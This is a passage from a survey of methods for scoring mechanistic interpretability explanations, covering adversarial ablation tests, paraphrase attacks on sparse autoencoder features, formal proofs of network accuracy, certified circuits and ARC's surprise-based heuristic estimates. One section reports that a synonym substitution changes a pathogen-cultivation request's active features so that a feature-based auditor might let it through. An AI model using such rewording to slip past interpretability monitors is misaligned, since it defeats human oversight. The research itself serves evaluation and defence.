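Redwood also experimented with learning explanations automatically, using a score with two extra requirements. The score penalized larger explanations, with size measured by the number of residual stream dimensions the model uses according to the explanation. It also required that an adversary not be able to change the output much by putting back parts treated as unimportant in the explanation.

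The penalty discourages explanations that keep everything, and the adversary discourages explanations that leave out parts whose effects cancel. In the earlier example, two components each add 5 and a third subtracts 5. An explanation that keeps only the first component fails when an adversary restores just the second, because the answer is then 5 too high.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, used a similar combination on a language model with 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into about 10,000 simple parts that were in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at any position in a text. A second network gives each part an importance g between 0 and 1 for the current input. The test then multiplies the part by

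m = g + (1 − g)r,

where the adversary chooses r between 0 and 1. A part with importance 1 always stays fully active, while the adversary can remove, weaken or keep a part with importance 0. It adjusts its choices in small steps to make the KL divergence from the original model as large as possible.

Random choices of r raised the model's loss only from 2.71 to 2.84. The adversary did far more damage, and the amount depended on how long it searched:

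| Steps of search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Stopping the search after 20 steps would have made the decomposition look fairly robust, so scores of this kind are comparable only if the searches were equally thorough. The evaluation also needs a new adversary. During training, the researchers continuously updated one set of adversarial choices. They worried that the decomposition might learn to trap that adversary in a weak strategy, so they started a fresh search for the evaluation.

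They also tested explanations of a single prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 58.6%. An explanation found without an adversary used six parts, and one found with an adversary used 150.

| What happens to the omitted parts | Probability of "her", 6 parts | Probability of "her", 150 parts |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 89.5% | 100% |
| Restored by random amounts | 96.9% | 99.9% |
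| Restored by an adversary | Below 0.05% | 44.3% |

The six-part explanation does very well on an ordinary test, even better than the model. It is partly right, because its parts closely match the two strongest pathways in the larger explanation. One pathway carries the information that the princess is female, and the other uses the verb "lost" to predict a pronoun. But the adversary shows that the rest of the network also matters. Bushnaq and colleagues think that the six parts fail to suppress other pathways that favour different words, and that the same problem probably affects many published circuits found without an adversary.

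However, an unrestricted adversary can be too strict a test. Suppose 10,000 inactive parts each add or subtract 0.01 at random. Their total is usually around 1 in size because most of the contributions cancel. If an adversary removes only the negative ones, the total becomes about 5,000 × 0.01 = 50. The adversary has produced this large change by exploiting noise, and an explanation that left out all 10,000 parts might still be good.

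To limit this, the researchers made the adversary use the same choices for all 128 texts in a batch, so that it had to find flaws that affect many texts. They still have no satisfying answer to how much robustness to demand, but suggest requiring it for the ablations that someone might perform. That makes sense for people who want to edit a model. The implications of the KL divergence of 40 for safety are less clear, because a user can change the model's input but cannot switch off chosen parts of its weights. The result shows that the omitted parts can matter in some combination, but not that any prompt produces that combination.

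### Attacking an explanation with paraphrases

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) limited their attacks to changes a user could make. They tested sparse autoencoders and transcoders from five model families with three kinds of paraphrase: replacing one word with a synonym, replacing all the content words before the target word, and having a language model rewrite the sentence. In one example, a request about cultivating a pathogen activated pathogen-related features. After a synonym substitution, the most active features described workplace culture instead, and an auditor relying on them might have let the request through.

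The Jaccard index measures the change by comparing the 20 most active features before and after the paraphrase. It divides the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. If the lists share ten features, the index is 10/30, or 0.33. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoders, the average over layers was 0.37 after a single synonym substitution and 0.13 after a full rewrite, or about 11 and 5 shared features. The most stable set, GPT-2's transcoders, scored 0.79 and 0.54.

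These numbers do not all reflect failures of the explanation, because if the model processes the paraphrase differently, an accurate explanation should change too. A single synonym changed GPT-2's own next-word prediction 21% of the time. A dictionary with the same features always active would score a perfect 1 but explain nothing, so Ladner and Althoff also measured how far the dictionary's output was from the activations it was supposed to reproduce. The attacks found larger gaps in GPT-2's later layers.

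Each successful attack gives a lower bound on the worst gap, which a better attack can only raise. An attack that finds nothing does not give an upper bound, because the explanation may fail on an input the attack never tried. The 20-step search on the 67-million-parameter model found a divergence of only 0.83, and continuing the same kind of search raised that figure almost fiftyfold. The IOI tests used only eight objects, so even a perfect result would have left every other object untested.

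A random sample with no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate in the distribution it came from, by the 3/N rule. A failed attack gives no such bound, even after 10,000 hand-picked prompts, because the prompts were not sampled at random. Neither method limits how bad the remaining failures are. Bounding the worst error requires an argument that also covers the untested inputs, such as the proofs in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) that a circuit stays close to its model throughout a continuous region of inputs.

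## Mathematical proofs and guarantees on part of the input space

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has run, because it is based on the network's weights. Gross and colleagues proposed using such proofs to score explanations. They reasoned that someone who understands a network should be able to prove things about it with less work than running it on every input. An explanation scores well if it leads to a short proof of a strong claim. As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out, this rewards both accuracy and simplicity.

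The claims they proved all have the form

average accuracy ≥ b.

Each proof consists of a program that reads the network's weights and computes b, and a mathematical argument that the program never returns a number above the true accuracy, whatever the weights. The argument is short compared with the computation, so proof length counts only the program's arithmetic operations. A proof's tightness is b divided by the true accuracy. In the podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross explained to Filan that the time researchers spend studying the network does not count toward the length.

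### Finding the largest of four numbers

The small network mentioned earlier, which picks the largest of four integers between 0 and 63, is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. Its task is called Max-of-K, with K = 4. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points, which had an average accuracy of 99.92%. All of them work in much the same way. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, so the largest gets most of the attention. It then copies whatever it attends to.

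Two proofs about the network's accuracy require no understanding of how it works. The trivial proof shows that accuracy is at least 0%, which takes no computation. The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) sequences. It gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations.

The simplest proof in between relies on one fact, that the network gets its answer by attending mainly to a single number. In the sequence 12, 40, 7, 25, the largest number is 40, and the network gives its answer at the position of the last number, 25.

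1. Form simpler sequences that keep the 40 and the final 25 and use only one other number from the original, such as 12, 40, 12, 25 and 7, 40, 7, 25.
2. Show mathematically that if the network is right on all the simpler sequences, it is also right on the original. Roughly, the original mixes the influences of 12 and 7, and a mixture can't do more harm than the more harmful of the two alone.
3. Have the program check the simpler sequences, assuming the least favourable order of the numbers.
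4. Count an original sequence as correct only if all its simpler versions pass.

The program now has to check fewer than 64³ (about 262,000) combinations of a largest, a last and a third number. The proof is called cubic because the number of operations it takes grows with the cube of the number of possible integers. It takes about 34 million (2²⁵) operations, and the accuracy it guarantees averages 95.3% over the 151 networks. With the same number of operations, brute force could check about four of the 16.8 million sequences.

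Cheaper proofs use more of the explanation:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with the cheapest treatment of attention | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

Unexplained dimensions are the numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour, assuming the structure used in the proof is right. Without any explanation, the network is a table with 64 output scores for each of the 16.8 million sequences, or about a billion entries (2³⁰). The cubic proof leaves about 16,000 numbers to look up, and the last proof in the table leaves about 4,000.

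### Understanding and proof length

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on each network: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 variants that need less computation. Proofs that left fewer dimensions unexplained tended to be shorter. Part of this correlation is nearly automatic, because a proof has to check by computation whatever its author has not explained.

Some of the proofs that need less computation replace the network's attention scores with a single pattern, in which attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. This pattern describes some of the 151 networks better than others. Among proofs of the same type, the bound was tighter for the networks that the pattern described better. In the type with the clearest trend, how well the pattern fit accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound. A more faithful explanation therefore got a better score without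 a longer proof.

If we pool all the strategies, however, proofs that use more of the explanation tend to give looser bounds, because they also simplify the network more and each simplification discards something. The score is therefore a pair of numbers, the length of the proof and the bound it gives. A proof that is both shorter and tighter than another is better, but the method has no rule for deciding whether a 95% bound that takes 34 million operations is better than a 70% bound that takes 2 million.

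The score avoids two problems that affect loss recovered. An explanation that keeps the whole model gains nothing, because it leads to the brute-force proof, which is the longest. A false explanation also can't produce a false guarantee, because the program must return a valid bound for any explanation.

A good bound still supports only the claims that the proof uses. The cubic proof, for instance, does not use the factor of 3.4 between neighbouring numbers. Replacing that part of the explanation with a false claim would leave the guarantee at 95.3%.

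### An average guarantee built from worst cases

The proof assumes the worst case for every unexplained error, so a guarantee of 95.3% average accuracy leaves about 790,000 sequences unproved. A typical network gets only about 13,000 sequences wrong, so it is right on nearly all of the unproved ones.

Someone who wants a guarantee about rare failures has the opposite complaint, because the theorem allows the network to fail on any of those 790,000 sequences. Gross told Filan that the same proof strategies can be adapted for such a guarantee. They divide the inputs into cases and bound the error in each, so a user can give more weight to dangerous cases or require that every case pass. He warned that the bounds might then be much worse.

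Most of these networks would fail a requirement that every case pass, because they make mistakes. The head usually copies numbers above about 6 reliably, but is less reliable on smaller ones. Sequences made up only of these smaller numbers are about 0.01% of the total, so they hardly affect the average, but anyone who knows about the weakness can enter one deliberately.

The guarantees also have a small gap unrelated to interpretability, because the mathematical argument treats the weights as exact real numbers, whereas computers round numbers. Gross and colleagues left this to future work and expect existing methods to handle it.

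### Structureless noise

The main obstacle was what the paper calls structureless noise, the small, random-looking numbers left after subtracting the main pattern from the attention scores. Ablation suggests that leftovers of this kind can be harmless. For example, removing the part of attention that depends on a number's position changed average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%. But a proof has to show that small leftovers cannot add up to a large error on any input it certifies.

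The difficulty grows when a network multiplies several matrices, as it does to compute attention scores. Suppose it multiplies four, and the leftover part of each has entries of size 0.1 with random signs. If the matrices have an inner width of 32, as in the Max-of-K network, each entry in the product of the leftover parts is a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms, each of size 0.1⁴ = 0.0001.

- With random signs, most terms cancel, and the sum is typically about √32,768 × 0.0001 = 0.018.
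- If all the terms had the same sign, the sum would be 32,768 × 0.0001 = 3.3.

A proof that uses only the sizes of the entries has to allow for 3.3, about 180 times the typical value. Similarly, when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix in the real network separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

Multiplying the matrices out gives the true error, and Gross thinks this would be computationally feasible even in a large model. But most networks have nonlinear steps such as ReLU between their matrices. The effect of the noise then depends on which neurons are active, and checking every possible combination can take as much computation as running the network on every input.

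A low score can therefore mean that the researchers misunderstood how the network does its task, or only that they could not prove that the leftover error terms cancel. In practice, the second problem is the larger one. Gross told Filan that essentially all of the work in the proofs for the toy networks goes into handling these terms. He compared this to explaining how a person grows, where a complete explanation would also have to show that no molecule in the body acts like a lethal poison.

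This makes proof length a harsh measure of how well someone understands a mechanism, but the demand is reasonable for a safety decision. A small hidden trigger can do serious harm, and researchers who study only the mechanisms they can see have no particular reason to find it.

### Proofs about group operations

The method has also helped settle the disagreement, mentioned earlier, about how small networks learn group operations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 small networks to combine permutations of five objects. There are 120 such permutations, which gives 14,400 possible input pairs.

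An earlier explanation, by Stander and colleagues, said that each neuron treats certain families of permutations (cosets) alike. Wu and colleagues found additional structure in how the neurons fit together. On their account, the network approximates a symmetric function, in which the score of a proposed answer depends only on how that answer relates to the correct one. They turned this into a proof in four steps:

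1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Compute how far its score for the correct answer exceeds its highest score for a wrong one. Because of the symmetry, one run of the idealised network settles this for all 14,400 pairs.
3. Bound how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible difference. The real network must be right on those.

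The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks and took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. For about half of the networks, it guaranteed nothing. The researchers inspected the weights and found that 45 networks did not fit their explanation, for example because some of the expected neurons were missing. Among the 55 that did fit, the average guaranteed accuracy was 91.7%. The weak guarantees helped the researchers find networks they did not understand, as a good score should.

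A proof based on the coset explanation guaranteed 0% for every network, even though all the networks do have the pattern Stander and colleagues described. The pattern leaves many details open, and the proof has to assume the worst about each. A true but incomplete explanation therefore got the same score as no explanation. Wu and colleagues accept that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, while an empty bound is only weak evidence against it.

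Intervention experiments have the opposite strengths, since they are better at refuting an explanation than at confirming it. Wu and colleagues took a network for which the coset explanation could not be right and repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on it. The results pointed in the same direction as before, which is a good reason to use both kinds of test.

Proofs have also exposed gaps in explanations of modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), earlier work had either left the MLP unexplained or described it by listing its output for every input, which compresses nothing. The paper explains the MLP as approximating an integral, with each neuron contributing one thin strip of the area under a curve. This gave a much shorter proof, but the bounds were loose. Gross attributed the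 looseness to nobody knowing why the strips the network had learned approximate the integral as well as they do.

### What a verified subset guarantees

These accuracy bounds are already guarantees on part of the input space, because the program certifies some inputs and counts all the others as failures. We can score any explanation verified on a subset of inputs the same way.

Suppose the verified inputs make up a share p of the distribution. Measure error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is a complete failure, and let e be the largest error on any verified input. Then

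total error = p × (average error on verified inputs) + (1 − p) × (average error on the rest).

The first average is at most e. Nothing is known about the second except that it can't exceed 1, so

total error ≤ pe + (1 − p).

If researchers verify 90% of the distribution and find no errors, then p = 0.9, e = 0 and the bound is 0.1. The explanation could still fail on up to 10% of inputs, which is 10,000 times the frequency of a trigger that occurs once in 100,000 inputs. To rule out failures as frequent as that trigger, they would have to verify more than 99.999% of the distribution.

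The bound also holds only if the error has a maximum. If the maximum is L instead of 1, the last term becomes (1 − p)L. The usual loss for a language model grows without limit as the probability the model gives the correct token approaches zero, so verifying 90% of inputs, or even 99.999%, puts no limit on the average loss.

Random sampling can improve the bound on failures. Suppose researchers also test 10,000 random inputs from the unverified 10% and find no failures. By the 3/N rule, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate in that part is below 0.03%, so the overall rate is below 0.003%. Without the proof, the same number of samples would have bounded the overall rate at 0.03%. Verifying 90% of the distribution therefore tightens the bound as much as testing ten times as many inputs, but a bound of 0.003% would still not rule out the trigger.

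### Who chooses the subset

In the Max-of-K proofs, the verified inputs are the ones the proof could handle. Some of the proofs that need less compute count a sequence as a failure if its second-largest number is too close to its largest, so the sequences they verify are mostly easy ones, in which the largest number is well above the rest. This doesn't undermine a claim about average accuracy, because the bound already counts the other sequences as failures. But it would make a report of "no errors on the inputs we verified" very misleading.

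A developer could choose an even more favourable subset. Gross notes that running a network on half of the inputs, chosen from those it gets right, proves an accuracy of 50% without any understanding of the network. An attacker chooses inputs the network gets wrong, so a subset that covers 90% of ordinary queries may cover none of the attacker's. Any figure for p therefore needs to come with the input distribution used to calculate it. It would also be better for someone other than the developer to choose the subset, before anyone knows where the proof will succeed.

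The most useful subsets to verify are those that software can recognise. If a system can detect whether a query belongs to the verified subset, it can refuse other queries or send them to a person, so the unverified inputs make the system less useful but not less safe.

Subsets defined by a rule are also more practical to verify. Nobody can check every possible text, so according to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), verification is feasible only for sets with a compact description, such as all strings that match a certain pattern. But most of what people type into a chatbot does not fit such a pattern.

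*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses automated solvers to check explanations of circuits on declared sets of prompts. These sets are still narrow. At the scale of GPT-2, the only verified task is closing quotation marks, and the researchers verified a component they had constructed rather than the mechanism the original model had learned. They also found a counterexample outside the declared set. A different set of prompts would need new certificates.

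### Circuits certified over continuous regions

Images suit verification better than text, because a small change to every pixel gives another valid image. A verifier can therefore reason about a continuous region around an image, which contains infinitely many inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan used this to find circuits with two kinds of guarantee:

- Input robustness means that the circuit's output stays within a set distance of the full model's for every input in the region, while the components outside the circuit have fixed values.
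- Patching robustness means that the circuit's output on a given input stays within that distance whatever values the outside components take, as long as they could take those values on some input in the region.

To check input robustness, the method joins the model and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A standard verification program then checks whether any input in the region makes the two outputs differ by more than the limit. The search for a circuit starts from the whole model and removes one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the guarantee still holds.

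They compared this with an ordinary search that checks the same limit only on sampled inputs. The models were small image classifiers and similar networks from the verification literature, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and images for guiding aircraft on the ground (TaxiNet). Sizes in the table are numbers of neurons for MNIST and numbers of convolutional filters (which detect local patterns in an image) for the other datasets.

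| Dataset | Ordinary circuits that held throughout the region | Ordinary size | Certified size | Time to find a certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

By construction, all the certified circuits held throughout the region. They were 2% to 26% larger than the ordinary ones, so the ordinary search had apparently discarded a few components that matter somewhere in the region. The ordinary search took less than half a second on average.

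The results for patching were similar. Circuits found with zero or mean ablation stayed faithful over the whole range of replacement values in 33% to 63% of cases. Certified circuits of about the same size always did, but finding one took an average of up to 90 minutes, depending on the dataset. These failures support the earlier evidence that a faithfulness score from one type of ablation may not hold when the replacement values change.

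### Four meanings of a minimal circuit

A guarantee is easy to get by keeping the whole model, so the researchers also define what it means for a circuit to contain nothing unnecessary. They give four definitions, from weakest to strongest:

- A quasi-minimal circuit has at least one component whose removal breaks the guarantee.
- In a locally minimal circuit, removing any single component breaks it.
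- In a subset-minimal circuit, removing any group of components breaks it.
- A cardinally minimal circuit is the smallest one that satisfies the guarantee.

A toy network illustrates the differences. It combines several components by XOR and always outputs its second input, x₂. Suppose one component supplies x₂ and two others each supply x₁. These three components form a circuit that gives the right output, because the two copies of x₁ cancel. Removing any one of them breaks the circuit, so it is locally minimal. It is not subset-minimal, because it still works when both copies of x₁ are removed together, which testing components one at a time would not reveal.

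This problem disappears if adding components to a valid circuit can never make it invalid. Ordinary faithfulness scores lack this property, but Hadad, Katz and Bassan prove that a combination of their two guarantees has it under conditions that include the range of replacement values covering every value the components outside the circuit could take on the inputs being certified. When the property holds, removing components one at a time gives a subset-minimal circuit.

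Finding the smallest circuit is harder. The method looks for small groups of components where every valid circuit must contain at least one member of each group, which gives a lower limit on the circuit's size. In some runs, the circuit it found was exactly that size, so no smaller valid circuit could exist. Few other methods in this field can prove that an explanation is as small as possible.

### How much the certificates cover

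In the accounting above, these certificates bound e, but their p is very small. Each covers slight variations of a few chosen images, and a new photograph will almost never be one of those variations. The certificates also show only that the circuit agrees with the model, so they still hold if both misclassify a traffic sign in the same way.

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes two reasons the method is difficult to extend to language models. First, attention multiplies activations by one another, which makes tight bounds harder to compute than in simpler networks. Second, the continuous regions consist of changes to the vectors that represent tokens. Most points in such a region do not correspond to any text, so a guarantee about them may have little practical meaning.

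*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that its search method would return the same circuit after a limited number of edits to the dataset used to find it. In its experiments, the certified circuits were also smaller and reproduced the model's behaviour better. Stability matters because an explanation that changes with a few examples is hard to trust, but it doesn't show that the circuit is correct.

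### Can proofs scale?

ARC funded the Max-of-K study but considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. ARC says a proof must rule out every incidental interaction, which usually means proving that some structure is absent.

Proving that there is no hidden structure is very hard, even in simple settings. The digits of π look random, for example, but nobody has proved that each digit appears equally often. In an image model, one neuron may detect curves and pass the result to a later neuron. To guarantee the later neuron's behaviour, a proof would have to show that no other neuron cancels the signal. Researchers normally assume that no such neuron exists unless someone finds one. ARC wants to make that kind of assumption rigorous instead of replacing it with a proof. Its estimate for the Max-of-K network approximates the errors instead of bounding them, and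 it came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

Gross told Filan that he had not yet met a fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs, but his optimism depends on changing the networks. Further training might suppress noise that does nothing. Other noise can't just be removed, because it comes from circuits that are useful elsewhere. He suggests arranging the network's internal directions systematically, so that a short argument is enough to show how little they interfere. He thinks this might be worthwhile where the stakes are extremely high. He does not expect proofs about models as companies deploy them to do much better than running the model and merging a few nearly identical cases.

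The two sides agree about today's large models but disagree about whether to change the network until a proof is possible or accept something weaker than a proof. Gross and colleagues themselves suggest that typical-case arguments might solve the noise problem.

The evidence so far is more encouraging for long inputs than for large networks. For networks that pick the largest of 20 numbers, checking every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof still guaranteed 88.4% accuracy in under two minutes. But these networks had only one layer and no MLP, so they lacked the nonlinear steps that make noise hardest to control.

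Changing a network so that we can prove things about it may also make it less capable. One way to limit errors is to restrict how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, such restrictions keep attention from focusing on one token as sharply as many algorithms need, and the resulting bounds still get looser with every layer. Gross's proposals are more targeted, but nobody has shown that they would preserve a large model's abilities.

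Writing the proofs is another bottleneck. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) notes that people have so far written them by hand, and proposes deriving them from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on several layers at once. The proof would treat each feature separately and then bound how much the features affect one another. At the start of the project, Gross expected the full bounds to be worthless unless there were nearly as many features as data points, but he still thought measuring the interactions would show researchers what their features leave out.

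AI systems could do much of the proof writing. Gross already considered them nearly good enough to write the long, routine proofs used to verify ordinary software. Using them would make proofs easier to find, but it would not help where no short proof exists for the noise.

A proof also needs an exact statement to prove, and nobody has one for "this model is safe". Gross suggests starting with a crude substitute, such as the claim that a second model would not flag the first model's output as dangerous on any text up to a certain length. He does not think anyone should rely on the second model's judgment, but he hopes that a sufficiently short proof would reveal which mechanisms produce the acceptable outputs, so that people could check whether those outputs are good or only look good.

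For high-stakes uses, he would prefer to have the large model write a smaller program for the task, then prove things about that program rather than about the model. This might well produce safer systems, but it would not measure how good an explanation of the model is.

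## Heuristic explanations scored in bits of surprise

ARC assumes, without proof, that small leftover terms do not add up to something large, unless someone finds a reason to think otherwise. This gives an estimate instead of a guarantee. ARC also proposes scoring the explanation behind the estimate by how much surprise it removes.

### Assuming no structure until someone finds some

The rule behind these estimates is the presumption of independence, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) set out in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. If we know how likely two events are but nothing about how they are related, we multiply their probabilities:

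P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B).

For the digits of π, we treat all ten digits as equally likely and neighboring digits as unrelated, so we expect a 0 in 1/10 of places and two 0s in a row in 1/100. We revise these estimates if someone later notices a connection between the digits.

A small circuit shows how a revision works. Its inputs a, b and c are each TRUE half the time. One gate computes "a AND b", another computes "b AND c", and a final AND gate combines the two results. The first two gates are each TRUE with probability 1/4, so the presumption of independence gives 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 for the final gate. But both gates use b. Pointing this out raises the estimate to 1/8, which is correct, because the final gate is TRUE exactly when all three inputs are.

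Revisions can be much larger than this. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so we expect about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes that differ by 2. All known corrections together raise this estimate by only about 30%. But the same reasoning predicts as many pairs of primes that differ by 1, and infinitely many as N grows. There is only one such pair, 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

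Unlike a valid proof, an estimate of this kind is defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn it even if every step was reasonable. The argument about consecutive primes gave a false conclusion a probability of 100% because it accounted for bad luck but not for structure it had missed. Similarly, if a heuristic argument puts the chance of a catastrophic output at one in a billion, that figure doesn't include the chance that the researchers overlooked a mechanism. ARC hopes to make such conclusions robust by searching thoroughly for structure.

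In mathematics, the presumption seems to work well. Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because they had no formal rules to stop them from accepting bad arguments. Number theory is also a favourable test, since mathematicians often propose a conjecture only after a heuristic argument suggests it.

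### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

An event with probability p has log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so ten heads in a row from a fair coin is 10 bits. ARC scores an explanation by adding two such quantities:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The surprise of the explanation is roughly the number of things that had to be true by coincidence for it to fit. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behaviour still seems once we accept the explanation. These play the same roles as a proof's length and the tightness of its bound, but both are in bits, so we can add them, and a lower total is better.

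ARC's worked example is a circuit with eight inputs. The inputs feed into two halves, each with seven AND or OR gates arranged in a tree, and NOT gates on some wires. A final OR gate combines the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations of inputs.

1. With no explanation, each output could have been TRUE or FALSE. The explanation costs 0 bits and leaves 256 bits of surprise.
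2. The final gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE on 3/4 of random inputs. Noticing that it is an OR and not an AND costs 1 bit. The surprise left is 256 × log₂(1/0.75) = 106.25 bits, for a total of 107.25.
3. The NOT gates follow a pattern. Each wire in the top half has a partner in the bottom half, which makes 15 pairs. In the eight pairs at the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate. In the other seven, either both wires have one or neither does. Partner signals therefore tend to disagree, which makes it less likely that both halves are FALSE. This raises the estimated probability of TRUE to 0.78125. The pattern costs 15 more bits and leaves 91.17, for a total of 107.17.
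4. Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. This costs 7 more bits, one for each pair of gates. The bottom half now always gives the opposite answer to the top half, so one of them must be TRUE. The total is 23 + 0 = 23 bits.

The figure of 0.78125 comes from following a correlation through the circuit. At the inputs, partner signals always disagree, so their correlation is −1. Each of the three layers of gates halves the correlation on average, because two partner gates are equally likely to be different, which preserves it, or the same, which roughly removes it. After three layers the correlation is −0.125, so the probability of TRUE is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125.

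### How much credit partial progress gets

The OR gate alone removes almost 149 bits of surprise, although a proof based on it would guarantee nothing, since an OR gate can output FALSE. An incomplete explanation can score well under surprise accounting because the method requires no worst-case assumptions about what the explanation omits.

Discovering the pattern of gates also earns credit step by step. The table extends ARC's calculation to a researcher who already knows the NOT pattern and discovers the pairs of opposite gates by working backwards from the output.

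| Pairs of opposite gates found | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 91.2 | 107.2 |
| The last pair | 17 | 76.7 | 93.7 |
| The last three pairs | 19 | 49.3 | 68.3 |
| All seven pairs | 23 | 0 | 23 |

But a correct discovery can fail to improve the score until the rest of the explanation is found. The NOT pattern accounts for 15 of the 23 bits in the full explanation, yet finding it improves the total by less than 0.1 bits, and finding only part of it makes the total worse. Suppose a researcher knows about the final OR gate and the eight pairs of wires at the inputs, but not about the NOT gates further along. Including the eight pairs adds 8 bits to the explanation but does not help to predict the output, because an unknown NOT gate could reverse any correlation before it reaches the end. The total rises from 107.25 to 115.25 bits, even though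 the discovery is correct and necessary for the full explanation.

A discovery therefore improves the score by making the behaviour more predictable, given what researchers already know. This is much better than a worst-case score that doesn't improve until the last mechanism is found, but a team that used the surprise score to decide which leads to follow could abandon a good one too early.

### When a lookup table is enough

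Researchers can always "explain" a behaviour by listing what happens on each input. For the circuit, the list takes 256 bits and leaves no surprise, so its total is the same as with no explanation. Christiano and colleagues had made this point about exhaustive proofs, which replace one mystery with a smaller one for every case, because each case seems to work out by coincidence.

According to ARC, a lookup table is a good enough explanation if no other explanation has a lower total number of bits. If a network has memorised the answers to 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions, a table of 1,000 bits may be the best explanation possible. If the questions instead ask whether each number up to 1,000 is even, and the network checks the last digit, an explanation that describes this check should need far fewer bits.

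ARC suggests checking whether a better explanation might exist by comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. Full understanding then means accounting for all the selection that produced the behaviour, which does not require describing every detail of the network.

In the example, the full explanation describes 23 coincidences, each with a probability of 1/2, so someone building random circuits of this shape would need about 2²³ (8.4 million) attempts to get one that fits. The circuit's designer chose the top half at random and then built the bottom half as its exact opposite, so there should be nothing more to find, barring a fluke. An explanation with a total of 107 bits could not be the best one, because only 23 bits of selection went into the circuit, and that much selection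 is very unlikely to produce 107 bits of surprise.

This definition is attractive because it gives researchers a stopping point. It is much harder to apply to a language model, because training makes an enormous number of small adjustments, and it is unclear how many bits of selection they represent.

The definition also assumes that surprising behaviour always has an explanation, an assumption ARC calls the No-Coincidence Principle. If a network's behaviour differs greatly from a heuristic estimate, the principle implies that some identifiable structure in the network is responsible. The principle is a conjecture, though the track record of heuristic arguments in mathematics gives it some support.

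### The estimate for the Max-of-K network

Gabriel Wu, then a visitor to ARC, drafted the heuristic estimate that came closer than the proofs to the Max-of-K network's true accuracy. The estimate roughly follows the cubic proof but treats the errors differently. The difference is like using the typical error of 0.018 instead of the worst-case error of 3.3 in the earlier example of four multiplied matrices.

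The estimate's accuracy shows that heuristic arguments can avoid the noise problem, but it is weaker evidence that the estimates reflect understanding. Everyone knew that these networks were almost always right, so guessing 100% would also have beaten the proofs. Unlike a proved lower bound, an estimate can also be too high. A more convincing test would use networks whose accuracy varies a lot and is unknown to the person making the estimate.

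### Who counts the bits?

ARC counts 1 bit for noticing that the final gate is an OR because it assumes that each gate was equally likely to be an AND or an OR. If the final gate were equally likely to be any of the 16 possible two-input gates, identifying it as an OR would take 4 bits. Nothing in the circuit determines which assumption is right.

A change like this can reverse a ranking only when the scores are close. The NOT pattern is ahead by 0.08 bits, so adding a tenth of a bit to its total would reverse the ranking. But no reasonable way of counting would make the explanation based on the OR gate better than the full one.

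In 2022, Christiano and colleagues sketched an early version of the score that differed more fundamentally, penalizing explanations for their length. They doubted that this exact form was right, since some steps in an argument are more surprising than others. Even in the circuit, an explanation's length can be a poor measure of how many coincidences it describes. The short sentence "The bottom half is the opposite of the top half" describes 22 separate ones.

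Scoring an explanation only by its length also ignores the time it takes to use. ARC's 2026 update discusses AlphaZero, a neural network that learned board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed determines everything about the network. This program would be an excellent explanation of all of AlphaZero's behaviour if only length counted, but predicting a move from it would require repeating the training. The update suggests that a proper description might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

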